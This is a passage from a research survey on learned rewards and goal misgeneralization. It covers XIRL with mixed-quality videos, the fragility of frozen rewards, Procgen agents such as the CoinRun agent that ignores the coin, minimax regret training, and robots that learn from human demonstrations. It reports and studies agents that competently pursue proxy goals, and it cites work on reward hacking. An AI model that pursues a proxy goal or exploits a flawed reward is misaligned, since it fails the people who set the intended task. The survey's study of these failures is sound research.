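XIRL assumes that every video ends in success. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) dropped this assumption in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*. They made trained agents act partly at random to collect equal numbers of videos in which zero, one, two or three blocks reached the zone. They trained each reward on 200 of these videos from each of three bodies (the short stick, the long stick and the gripper), and then used it to train a fourth, the medium stick.

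With 200 successful videos per body, XIRL taught the medium stick to push all three blocks into the zone quickly and consistently. With the mixed videos, the agent could not get a single block close to the zone. Mattson and colleagues had XIRL calculate the goal embedding from a separate set of images of the finished task, so bad final frames in the goal embedding can't explain the failure. The likely cause is the encoder, because cycle-consistency training is designed to match stages in every pair of videos, even when one shows an agent that makes no progress.

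The learned reward's behaviour supports this explanation. In a failed attempt that Mattson and colleagues plotted, the reward learned from mixed videos still jumped upwards, in effect counting elapsed time as progress. They suggest that the alignment pushed the endings of failed and successful videos together, so that the end of any attempt looked like success.

The reward learned from successful videos did not have this error in the same example. It stayed low during the failed attempt, and in a successful one it kept rising even while the agent moved away from the zone to fetch more blocks. Zakka and colleagues show similar results in real videos of people and hand tools moving pens into a mug and then into a glass. An attempt that left the pens in the mug earned about half the reward of a complete one, and an attempt that dropped them outside the glass earned little. The encoder had trained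 on other videos of the same hands and tools, so these videos don't test whether the reward works for unseen bodies. None of the examples shows a robot pushing a finished block back out of the zone, so they barely test how the reward responds when progress is undone.

Mattson and colleagues tried to repair the damage with three kinds of feedback. They simulated all of it from the intended reward, so it was more consistent than a person's judgements would be:

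- *Pairwise comparisons.* The learner received 5,000 judgements about which of two videos was better, and it learned a reward directly from them. This repaired most of the damage.
- *Ratings.* The learner sorted the videos into 18 groups of similar quality and aligned them only within each group. This worked almost as well and needed only about 600 ratings.
- *Triplets.* The learner received rankings of three videos at a time and used them to train the encoder. This method performed poorly, although it received far more feedback than the others.

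Neither of the successful repairs matched XIRL with good demonstrations. The agent trained on comparisons also learned a slightly different task. It tried to get as many blocks as possible into the zone with a single push, and its learned reward gave it little incentive to continue once two blocks were in. An intended reward that counts blocks would give this behavior a moderately good score, even though the agent stops too early for a user who needs all three blocks moved.

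The medium stick is also an easy new body to test on, because its length is between those of two bodies in the training videos. Holding out the gripper, as Zakka and colleagues did, would have been a harder test of the repairs.

### Agreement with labels does not predict training

Researchers often test a learned reward by checking whether it ranks recorded attempts correctly, which takes much less computation than training a new agent. Mattson and colleagues did both. They used each reward to score 400 mixed-quality videos of the medium stick, which was absent from that reward's training data, and compared the resulting order with the order under the intended reward. *Kendall's tau* measures this agreement from −1 for a completely reversed order to 1 for a perfect match.

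| Learned reward | Kendall's tau | Pairs ranked correctly | Result of training the medium stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | 0.80 | 85% | Good, but settles for one push |
| XIRL, successful videos | 0.78 | 84% | Best, all three blocks |
| XIRL, mixed videos | 0.61 | 75% | No block near the zone |
| Classifier for finished tasks | 0.61 | 76% | Poor |
| Ratings | 0.52 | 71% | Almost as good as comparisons |
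| Triplets | 0.44 | 67% | Poor |

The mixed-video reward ranked more pairs correctly than the reward built from ratings, but the agent trained on it learned nothing useful. Choosing between the two rewards by their agreement with labels would have meant picking the worse one for training.

The change of body did not cause this mismatch. The rewards, including the one that failed in training, ranked videos of the unseen medium stick about as well as they ranked new videos of the three familiar bodies. For the reward from comparisons, tau was 0.80 for the medium stick and between 0.79 and 0.81 for the others.

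The two tests differ in who chooses the situations. Recorded videos show what earlier agents did, and a reward can rank most of them correctly but still be badly wrong about a few states. An agent in training looks for whatever scores highest, so it may seek out those states. Ranking errors in ordinary situations may do less harm, as long as the reward still guides the agent correctly at each step.

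### New agents in the same body

A frozen reward can fail even when the body stays the same. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards learned from comparisons between short pieces of behaviour. In the usual procedure, an agent, which they call the *sampler*, develops together with its reward. The sampler tries things out, a labeller compares the results, the reward improves, and the sampler trains further on it. McKinney and colleagues then froze the final reward and used it to train a new agent, the *relearner*, from a random start.

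Their main test used the "half-cheetah", a simulated two-legged runner. They varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million time steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons the same. They learned ten rewards at each setting and trained five relearners on each reward. When the samplers trained for longer, they performed better, but the relearners performed worse.

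McKinney and colleagues attribute this to the behaviour the labeller saw. A sampler that trains for longer soon runs well, so nearly all the comparisons are between good runs. The frozen reward therefore contains little information about how to get from flailing to running, which a new agent has to learn first. The sampler could still perform well because it had learned those early stages under earlier versions of the reward.

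A smaller experiment shows how relearners can go wrong. An agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms connected by a doorway. Samplers mostly stayed inside, so the data covered little of the outer room, and the reward network sometimes assigned high values to places there. Some relearners went to those places and earned almost none of the intended reward, while others did better than their samplers. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the rewards of five separately trained networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging helps because the networks are unlikely to all make the same mistake. If one network assigns a reward of 10 to a spot in the outer room and the other four assign it 0, the average is only 2, so an agent that earns 3 by staying inside has no reason to go there.

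These experiments used synthetic preferences and simple intended rewards, and the longer training that hurt relearners in the half-cheetah had no significant effect in the small worlds. Still, the explanation suggests that changing the body carries a particular danger. A relearner in the old body leaves the familiar states mainly while it is still clumsy, but a robot with a different shape may leave them permanently, because its best way of doing the task can pass through states that no demonstrator visited.

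*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a method that uses feedback to correct a flawed reward function. New agents trained from scratch on the corrected rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, the new agent did worse when it trained for much longer than the agents used in the repair had. The paper recommends training a new agent for the same number of steps as in the repair.

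That advice is hard to follow when the body changes, because different bodies can take very different amounts of time to learn the same task. In the sweeping experiments, Zakka and colleagues trained the long stick for 75,000 steps and the gripper for 500,000. If an engineer had repaired the reward using the long stick and then stopped training the gripper at 75,000 steps, the gripper might not have learned the task yet. Training it for longer would mean relying on the reward well past the point where anyone had checked it.

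## Experiments on game-playing agents that keep their skill and lose the goal

An agent can train on the correct reward, collect it reliably, and still skilfully pursue the wrong goal once its surroundings change, even though its body stays the same. This is called *goal misgeneralization*. It can happen when training allows a *proxy goal*, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal during training but different behaviour elsewhere.

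### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues were the first to show trained agents keeping their skill but losing the goal. They adapted games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games that a program generates in endless variations. Their agents learned from screen pixels, training on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the monsters and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

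An agent like this sometimes hits the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the coin less often than that, so it had some influence on them. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, making the coin invisible barely changed the agents' scores.

Fairly small changes to training prevented most of the failures. Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement when they placed the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning on the new levels without reward information and then pursued the coin correctly.

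The habit of going to the reward's usual location was harder to remove in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. If the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region where cheese could appear was quite large.

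In a second maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not rely on location. Langosco and colleagues then offered the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. As *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, this is a failure only if the designer intended the agent to seek the line. The training reward fits "the line" and "the yellow thing" equally well.

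In the third game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback, as keys do here.

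### Telling a changed goal from lost skill

To check whether the new levels had broken the agents' skills, Langosco and colleagues counted how often agents in CoinRun died or got stuck, which is a failure of skill, separately from how often they reached the end of the level without the coin.

They also propose a formal test that compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ through a grid. Either an agent was heading for some square, or a "device" was following a fixed rule that reacts only to the cell in front of it. The probability of the path under each explanation is a weighted average,

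$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $R$ runs over the possible goals, $d$ over the possible rules, and $\eta$ is the weight that each one gets in advance. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of the intended reward but the agent explanation fits its paths better.

Langosco and colleagues compared the agent and device explanations on a 20-by-20 grid. By their figures, the agent explanation was about eight million times as likely as the device explanation for paths that went straight to the goal's former location. The probability of an agent was 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. Because the researchers scripted these paths, the results show that the test can separate the two cases, but not how it would classify the trained CoinRun agents. The calculation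 also becomes intractable in large environments.

For a case to count, Shah and colleagues also require that the agent could still do the intended task. Their main example is an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow this partner. When Shah and colleagues tested the agent with its view flipped upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of skill. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it skilfully followed the partner past every obstacle. It was penalised repeatedly and did much worse than an agent that moved at random, although it could observe its own rewards.

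An agent can also change its setting by succeeding. In another of their games, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it, and each shield it collects destroys one monster. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them, so collecting shields was useful. In episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters, and they switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

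A third game is harder to classify. The agent earns reward for chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. As it got better at chopping, it cut down nearly all of them, and it learned to chop sustainably only after a long period with almost no reward. Shah and colleagues treat this as a misgeneralized goal. Their standard requires that a little tuning would have been enough to make the agent chop sustainably, and the agent's slow learning leaves some doubt about that.

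Later work sometimes uses the term "goal misgeneralization" more loosely. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) applies it in a case study to an agent that has to reach a goal while avoiding lava and gets stuck when the goal or the lava moves. By the 2022 standard, this looks more like lost skill, since the agent does not competently pursue anything.

These experiments don't show how often goals go wrong in practice. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, and the same is true of Langosco and colleagues' games. A similar failure may occur outside games when robots carry out a familiar task instead of the requested one.

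### Levels that expose a proxy goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of when training permits this failure. It describes an environment as a collection of *levels*. A level $\theta$ fixes where the agent starts and the dynamics. In a maze, for example, it sets the walls and the position of the cheese.

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal $\tilde R$ is also optimal for the true goal $R$:

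$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible value under the true goal. Suppose the true goal is to reach the cheese in a maze and the proxy is "go to the corner". Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing for some $C$. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so training on it can never discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy.

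Goal misgeneralization becomes a danger when distinguishing levels are rare in training but common afterwards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this change a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, and write $\alpha$ for the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ for their larger share in use.

### Why an average permits the failure and a maximum does not

Standard training searches for a policy with the highest average value over the training levels. Real training is never perfect, so the theory assumes that training may return any policy within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best.

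Theorem 1 concerns this kind of training, with values on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy counts as good enough in training but, once deployed, is optimal for the proxy goal and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best value for the true goal.

Suppose 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing, the tolerance is 2%, and a mouse that takes the shortest route to the cheese earns 0.9 in every maze. A mouse that always goes to the corner also earns 0.9 if the cheese is there, but nothing otherwise.

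| Policy | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | Training average | Largest regret in any maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 0.9 | 0 | 0.891 | 0.9 |

The averages differ by 0.009, which is within the tolerance of 0.02, so training may produce either mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the mouse that goes to the corner loses the full 0.9.

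The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Raising the share of distinguishing levels above the tolerance does not completely remove the danger. If 3% of the mazes are distinguishing, a mouse that always goes to the corner would lose 0.027 and fail the standard, but one that ignores the cheese in only two-thirds of those mazes would lose 0.018 and pass.

The last column of the table shows the *regret*, which is how far the agent's actual policy falls short of optimal. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose largest regret on any level is smallest. In effect, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those.

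Theorem 2 guarantees that any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value on any mix of levels it later meets. Because a policy can see which level it is in, one policy can behave optimally in all of them, so the minimum is zero. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 in every level, and therefore on average over any mix of levels. This standard can be applied without knowing the proxy goal in advance. The mouse that goes to the corner does not meet it, however rare the mazes in which its regret is 0.9.

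An adversary that picked the levels with the lowest value would be less useful, because it could keep choosing mazes where the cheese is walled off. Every policy gets zero reward in these mazes, so the agent learns nothing. Regret is zero in these mazes because even the best policy cannot reach the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state two practical assumptions. Engineers must be able to train the agent on distinguishing levels once the adversary has identified them, for example in a simulator, and the reward must be reliable in those levels. The second assumption is demanding because designers are most likely to have written the wrong reward for unusual situations, such as the lava that the designer in *Inverse Reward Design* never considered. If the reward is wrong there, minimax regret training will teach the wrong behaviour more thoroughly.

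### How regret-based training did in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three games on 13-by-13 grids. Two resemble Langosco and colleagues' corner maze and their game of keys and chests. In the third, cheese usually lies on a dish, and the mouse may learn to look for the dish instead of the cheese. To make that failure clearer, they encoded the dish's position six times in the mouse's observations. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

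*Domain randomization* draws levels from this fixed mix, so it represents standard training. Its agents misgeneralized when few of the levels were distinguishing ones. To avoid this, they needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner maze and in keys and chests, but only about 1% with the dish. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

Two regret-based methods, PLR and ACCEL, approximated the adversary. PLR stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them. ACCEL also creates new levels by making small edits to stored ones. Both need an estimate of the best achievable value. One estimator used the agent's highest score so far on the level, and the other calculated the true optimum with a graph algorithm, which is practical only in small worlds like these.

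In the corner maze, when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, all the regret-based combinations generalized correctly, while domain randomization failed. ACCEL with the exact optimum was robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, even 0.001%.

Each of the other combinations failed when the share of distinguishing levels fell below some threshold. PLR cannot replay a level it has never drawn, and the edits in the main experiments could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. In a further experiment where edits could create distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent the failure even when the original mix had none.

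In the keys and chests environment, ACCEL with the ordinary estimator did worse than domain randomization. Suppose the agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. The estimator treats one chest as the best possible result and calculates zero regret, so the adversary drops the level when the agent has most to learn from it.

Estimating regret in complex environments remains an open problem. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that calculating exact regret is intractable in these environments because it requires the optimal policy, so practical methods use rough approximations. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) aims to improve these approximations.

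Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that measuring performance against the optimum, as even exact regret does, cannot separate a disappointing result from a harmful one. In the dishes example, a robot with hands that could have earned 40 but stands idle has a regret of 40. A push-bar robot with no cart, whose best option is to do nothing, also has a regret of 40 if it sweeps all four dishes onto the floor.

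Marklund and colleagues propose comparing the value of an outcome with the *baseline value*, which is the value of what would have happened without the agent. The baseline is 0 in both dish examples, so the idle robot has done no harm, and the sweeping robot's −40 counts as harm. They measure how bad a harmful outcome is using a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. An agent that brings the world most of the way down to that point has undone most of what people had built up.

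### Is "goal" only a description of the behaviour?

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, an agent's goal must be a non-trivial task on which the agent scores nearly as well as possible, but the agent need not represent the goal internally or want to pursue it. The requirement rules out rewards invented to fit the agent's behaviour. Any behaviour is optimal for some reward, such as one given for exactly that behaviour, so without the requirement a sceptic could say that "the agent's goal is to reach the end of the level" merely restates that it runs there.

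Langosco and colleagues' own results partly support the sceptic. In the keys and chests game, their agent was sometimes distracted by the pictures in a corner of the screen showing the keys it had already collected, and it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. An agent whose goal was to own keys would have no reason to do that. Their agent may just have learned to move towards anything that looks like a key.

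One reply is that a goal can predict behaviour in situations nobody has yet observed. The CoinRun agent's training fit two possible goals equally well, moving right and reaching the wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with a wall the agent could pass through. The agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which fits the first goal and contradicts the second.

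The same test complicates the idea that an agent has one goal. During training, these agents also learn a *critic*, a network that guides the policy by estimating how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the policy moved the agent straight through it. "The agent's goal" therefore has to mean the goal that fits the policy's behaviour.

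Brown and Young (2026) tested prediction on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Twelve agents learned one target, and 96 learned one target and then another. Each agent then faced all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. For each agent, they gave every object a score, with a larger gap between two scores indicating a stronger preference. They used scores fitted to three-quarters of the data to predict the rest, and correctly identified which object the agent preferred in 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

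The agents could have had preferences that no set of scores would fit, such as preferring crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Training could not have enforced consistent preferences, because the agents had only seen one object at a time.

Brown and Young also predicted preferences from an agent's training history alone. In their model, each colour and shape has a value, and training on an object raises the values of its features until they add up to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4 and both values rise equally fast. An agent that trains on a red cross gives 2 to red and 2 to crosses. If it then trains on a black cross, the total starts at 2, so crosses rise to 3 and black gets only 1. An agent that had trained only on the black cross would have given black 2.

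In Brown and Young's agents, features from the first target kept their value after the second stage of training, and new features gained less value when another feature appeared in both targets. Brown and Young also fitted a version of the model only to agents with one target, and it predicted the preferences of agents with two. Engineers therefore cannot assume that retraining an agent for a new setting replaces its old goal.

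These results answer the objection that goals only redescribe past behaviour, but they do not show that the agents plan. An agent that only moved towards whatever attracted it most would also have consistent scores. The experiment used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one training run per agent. Its agents generally relied more on shape than on colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent chose the yellow gem over the red line, so the features that matter seem to depend on the setup.

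Some planning agents contain something closer to an explicit goal. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studies agents that generate target states and then try to reach them. Most of these agents accepted even targets that were impossible to reach, and learning to reject such targets improved their performance. An experimenter can inspect the target in such an agent instead of inferring it from the agent's path.

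### Could a new body be one more kind of level?

The definitions of a level in these papers seem to allow a change of body to count as a change of level, though none of the papers treats it that way. A level sets the dynamics, and two bodies with the same states and actions differ only in their dynamics. By this inference, the ant with disabled front legs and the cart with crossed steering cables count as separate levels.

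In the dish example, the arm that can release dishes only over the counter is a non-distinguishing level for the proxy goal "empty table", and the push-bar robot is a distinguishing one. Suppose an engineer trains one policy for a fleet with 99 such arms for every push-bar robot. On a scale from the worst value in this fleet (−40) to the best (34.39), a policy that sweeps the dishes onto the floor loses the whole range in the push-bar robot, but only 1% on average across the fleet. Standard training with a tolerance of 2% could accept that policy. An adversary that maximised regret would make the policy practise in the push-bar robot.

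The policy would have to know which body it is in, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens when the agent cannot see its level. Suppose two bodies look the same to the policy but need opposite commands, so that the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve is 0.4. Nothing in minimax regret training then pushes regret below 0.4 in any body. With a tolerance of 0.02, the policy could have a regret of up to 0.42 in a third body that it can recognise and could have controlled perfectly.

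Bodies that take different commands could share one list of actions, some of which do nothing in some bodies. Procgen's games already share a list of 15 actions, 11 of which have no effect in the maze, according to *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

The reward is a bigger obstacle, because minimax regret training needs the true reward in every body, and a robot that learns from demonstrations can only estimate it from someone else's body. The guarantee also covers only the bodies in the training set, so it would not extend to a robot designed later.

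## Experiments that teach robots with data from people and other robots

Engineers who teach physical robots rarely have a reward function they trust, even for one body. More often they record demonstrations and train a policy to copy them. Recording demonstrations on a robot is slow and expensive, so many laboratories add recordings of people or other robots. The new robot then learns its task from bodies unlike its own, and the recordings have no labels to separate what the demonstrator wanted from what was convenient for the demonstrator's body.

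### How a hand movement becomes a robot action

A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy built from a vision-language model, a neural network already trained on large numbers of images and texts. Engineers then train this network on robot demonstrations until it can turn camera images and an instruction into movements. This training only teaches the model to reproduce the demonstrations, so it yields no separate reward function that an experimenter could freeze and give to another body.

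Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with $\pi_{0.5}$, a model of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence. On longer tasks, it first writes a short subtask, such as putting a necklace in a jewellery box, and then predicts the next stretch of motion from the images and the subtask. For a robot with two arms and wheels, each moment of motion is a list of 16 numbers: six for the position and orientation of each hand, one for the opening of each gripper, and two for the movement of the base.

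To get similar numbers from people, data collectors wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist. Software reconstructed the head's movement and the positions of 17 points on each hand. Points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger defined a stand-in for the robot's hand, and the action was the movement of this stand-in from its current pose. The head camera's movement stood in for the movement of the robot's base. It is hard to tell from a human hand how far open a gripper would be, so the model learned when to open and close its grippers from robot data alone. Kareer and colleagues thus settled part of the correspondence problem themselves before training began.

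### Four tests of human-to-robot transfer

In each test, the human recordings showed something that the robot's own data lacked. Kareer and colleagues collected three hours of human data for each of three tasks and five hours for the fourth. For each task, they mixed the human data in equal parts with robot data from the most similar task, and compared training on this mix with training on the robot data alone.

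| Task | What only the human data showed | What earned points | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | The kitchen used in the test | All three bottles on the rack | 32% | 71% |
| Dresser | The bedroom used in the test | Necklace in the jewellery box and hair clip in the organiser | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | Each of nine items in the trash can or the bin, as appropriate | 53% | 63% |
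| Eggs | Sorting by colour | Each white egg in the left carton, each brown egg in the right one, and each closed carton | 57% | 78% |

Each experiment had only 20 to 40 runs, so the gain on the dresser is less certain than the larger gain on the spice rack. In the first three tests, the human data could have helped in several ways, for instance by making a rack in an unfamiliar kitchen easier for the robot to recognise.

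The egg test comes closer to isolating whether knowledge of the task's goal transfers. The robot data showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human data showed people sorting them. Without the human data, the robot could pick up and pack eggs but chose between the cartons nearly at random. A white egg is about as easy to carry to the left carton as to the right, so the robot mainly lacked the sorting rule.

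Half of the training mixture showed grippers packing eggs without regard to colour, and the other half showed human hands sorting them by colour. The model could have fitted both halves by sorting only when it saw human hands. The improvement suggests that it applied at least some of the human behaviour to the robot, though differences in the wording of the instructions may have helped.

The exact size of the effect is unclear. Kareer and colleagues describe the 57% and 78% figures as sorting accuracy, but their scoring rule also gives a point for closing each carton. A robot that packed all twelve eggs at random and closed both cartons would average 8 of 14 points, or 57%. If the figures count only eggs, random packing would average 50%. Kareer and colleagues also report that the robot trained with human data placed four more eggs correctly on average. A rise of 21 percentage points accounts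 for at most three more eggs, so the two policies probably also differed in how many eggs they packed or how many cartons they closed.

Even a perfect score would not show which rule the robot had learned. If people always put the white eggs on the left, the robot could have learned "white goes left" or "keep the colours apart". An experimenter could distinguish the two by putting a brown egg in the left carton before the robot starts.

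### The role of earlier training

Human recordings helped only models that had already learned from varied robot data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with six starting models. One was a vision-language model with no robot training. Four had been trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the scene-task combinations in the data for the target type of robot. The last had also been trained on data from many other kinds of robot.

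The human data did not help at 0% or 25%, or at 50% on the dresser. It helped substantially at 75% and 100%, and the benefit grew when earlier training included other robots. On the eggs, more varied earlier training soon stopped improving the policy that had only robot data, but it kept making the human data more useful. Varied experience therefore helped the model learn the sorting rule from people, but did not supply the rule itself. The starting points probably differed in the amount of data as well as its variety, so the experiment does not show which of the two mattered.

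On the egg and dresser tasks, human data worked almost as well as a similar amount of data from the target robot. It was less effective for clearing the table, where it helped about as much as 400 demonstrations on a different robot arm.

Kareer and colleagues suggest that varied training leads the model to represent people and robots in the same way. They gave each fine-tuned model human and robot recordings and averaged 200 of its internal output vectors for each input. They plotted the averages in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar points close together. Without earlier robot training, the human and robot points formed separate clusters. With more varied training, the clusters overlapped more and the robots gained more from the human data.

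These plots fit the explanation but do not establish it. Overlap and performance both rose with earlier training, so one may not have caused the other, and a two-dimensional plot can distort the distances between the original vectors. Overlap also does not show that the model matched the right things, because a model that represented every egg identically, whatever its colour and whoever held it, would produce perfectly overlapping points but could not sort the eggs. A better test would alter the representation, for example by removing information about whose hand is in the picture, and check whether the robot then sorts differently.

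### Transferring a motion or a strategy

A robot can benefit from a demonstration without being able to find its own way to the same result. Ai and colleagues call it *motion-level transfer* when the robot keeps the path of the hand or the pattern of contact and changes only how its joints produce it, and *strategy-level transfer* when the robot has to find another way to the goal.

In their garment example, the slower robot needs the second kind because it has to unfold the cloth in stages. If it copied the faster robot's shaking, its hand might follow the right path while the cloth stayed folded. A test that compared only the two robots' hand paths would still give that attempt a high score.

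The four tests of human-to-robot transfer mostly require motion-level transfer, because a person and a two-armed robot can pick up an egg and set it down in much the same way. The sorting rule changes where each egg should go, but not how the robot needs to move it. The result therefore provides evidence that a robot can learn a new goal from people, but little evidence about whether it can invent a new strategy.

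Ai and colleagues also recommend that studies distinguish tests of a new combination of robot and task from tests of a robot that is entirely new to the model. The egg test is of the first kind, since the model had already learned how that type of robot moves. For the second kind, they ask researchers to report how the new robot differs from the training robots, because readers get little idea of how difficult the transfer is from the word "unseen".

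### What a narrow gripper cannot teach

Even on the same arm, trials with two different grippers can reveal different things about a task. In *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation*, Yaseen, Thill and Raja (2026) simulated an arm with either of two grippers, one opening to 85 millimetres and the other to 140. People had marked places on objects as suitable for a grasp. The simulated robot tried each place from five directions, and the place counted as usable if at least one attempt lifted the object stably. A neural network learned to predict the usable places from the object's shape and a description of the robot.

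They measured *overlap*, the number of places that are both predicted and usable, divided by the number that are either. For grasps that wrap around a rounded body, such as a can, a network that had learned from the narrow gripper scored 26.63% on the wide one, and a network that had learned from the wide gripper scored 63.26%. The table's caption suggests that each network was tested on the gripper it had not learned from, but the discussion treats both as tested on the wide one. The discussion is more plausible, because 99.80% of the second network's predicted places were usable, and many should have been unusable if the test had used the narrow gripper.

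The network trained with the narrow gripper found only 26.67% of all usable places, although 99.45% of the places it predicted were usable. It missed so many because the narrow gripper could not close around large objects. One of the cans is 102 millimetres across, for example, so every attempt to grasp it with that gripper failed, and the network learned to treat the can as unsuitable. For ordinary grasps, the two networks scored about the same, at 42.72% and 41.09%.

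This is closer to a capability failure than to an unnoticed change of meaning. A robot with the wide gripper would leave many cans alone, but it would seldom try to grasp an unsuitable place. As with the person who cannot reach the top shelf, the cause is that a body provides no successful examples of what it cannot do. In a separate comparison, giving the network the robot's dimensions raised average overlap by only 1.18 percentage points. The study used just two grippers, both in simulation, so it cannot show how much such information would help across more varied bodies.

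### Demonstrations the robot cannot perform

The opposite problem arises when the demonstrator can do more than the learner. *X-Diffusion* (Pace, Dan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who slides their fingers under a plate to lift it, while a robot with a simple gripper may do better to push the plate across the table. About half of the human demonstrations failed when replayed on a robot arm. Policies trained on all the human demonstrations together with robot data sometimes copied side grasps that the robot could not carry out.

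Pace and colleagues use the human data only as rough guidance. Their robot has a *diffusion policy*, which produces a movement by removing noise from random numbers in steps. During training, the policy receives recorded movements with different amounts of noise added and learns to restore them. Heavy noise hides the details of a grasp but leaves the general course of the movement. For instance, if a person's hand approaches a pan three centimetres lower than the gripper does, twenty centimetres of noise hides that difference but not the hand's later movement of a metre to a plate.

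A classifier estimates whether each noisy movement came from the robot. For a human movement $A$ in state $s$, the policy starts to learn from it at noise step

$$k^\star = \min\{k : c(k, A^k, s) \ge 0.5\},$$

where $A^k$ is the movement after $k$ steps of added noise and $c$ is the classifier's estimated probability that it came from the robot. A movement that suits the robot passes this test early and can teach fine details. A grasp from the side passes only under heavier noise, so it teaches little more than where to go.

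Each of five tasks had 100 human demonstrations but only five from the robot. The method succeeded more often than all the alternatives, by 16% on average. It also did better than a policy trained without the human demonstrations that failed on replay. Movements that a robot cannot perform can therefore still contain useful information about the task. However, each method had only ten runs per task. The five robot demonstrations also already showed a workable strategy, so the robot did not have to discover one from the human data.

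*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot's own experience to estimate which demonstrated movements the robot can perform. A neural network learns to reconstruct the movements the robot has made so far. Demonstrated movements that the network reconstructs badly get little weight in training. As the robot gains experience, more of the demonstrations gain weight.

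In a test of this method, a simulated point had to reach a goal eight metres away without exceeding a speed limit. When half the demonstrations were too fast, the method succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 15% for ordinary imitation and 20% for a method that weights demonstrations by their apparent quality. When only two of five demonstrated routes were feasible, it succeeded in 100% of trials, compared with 50% for ordinary imitation and 20% for the weighting method.

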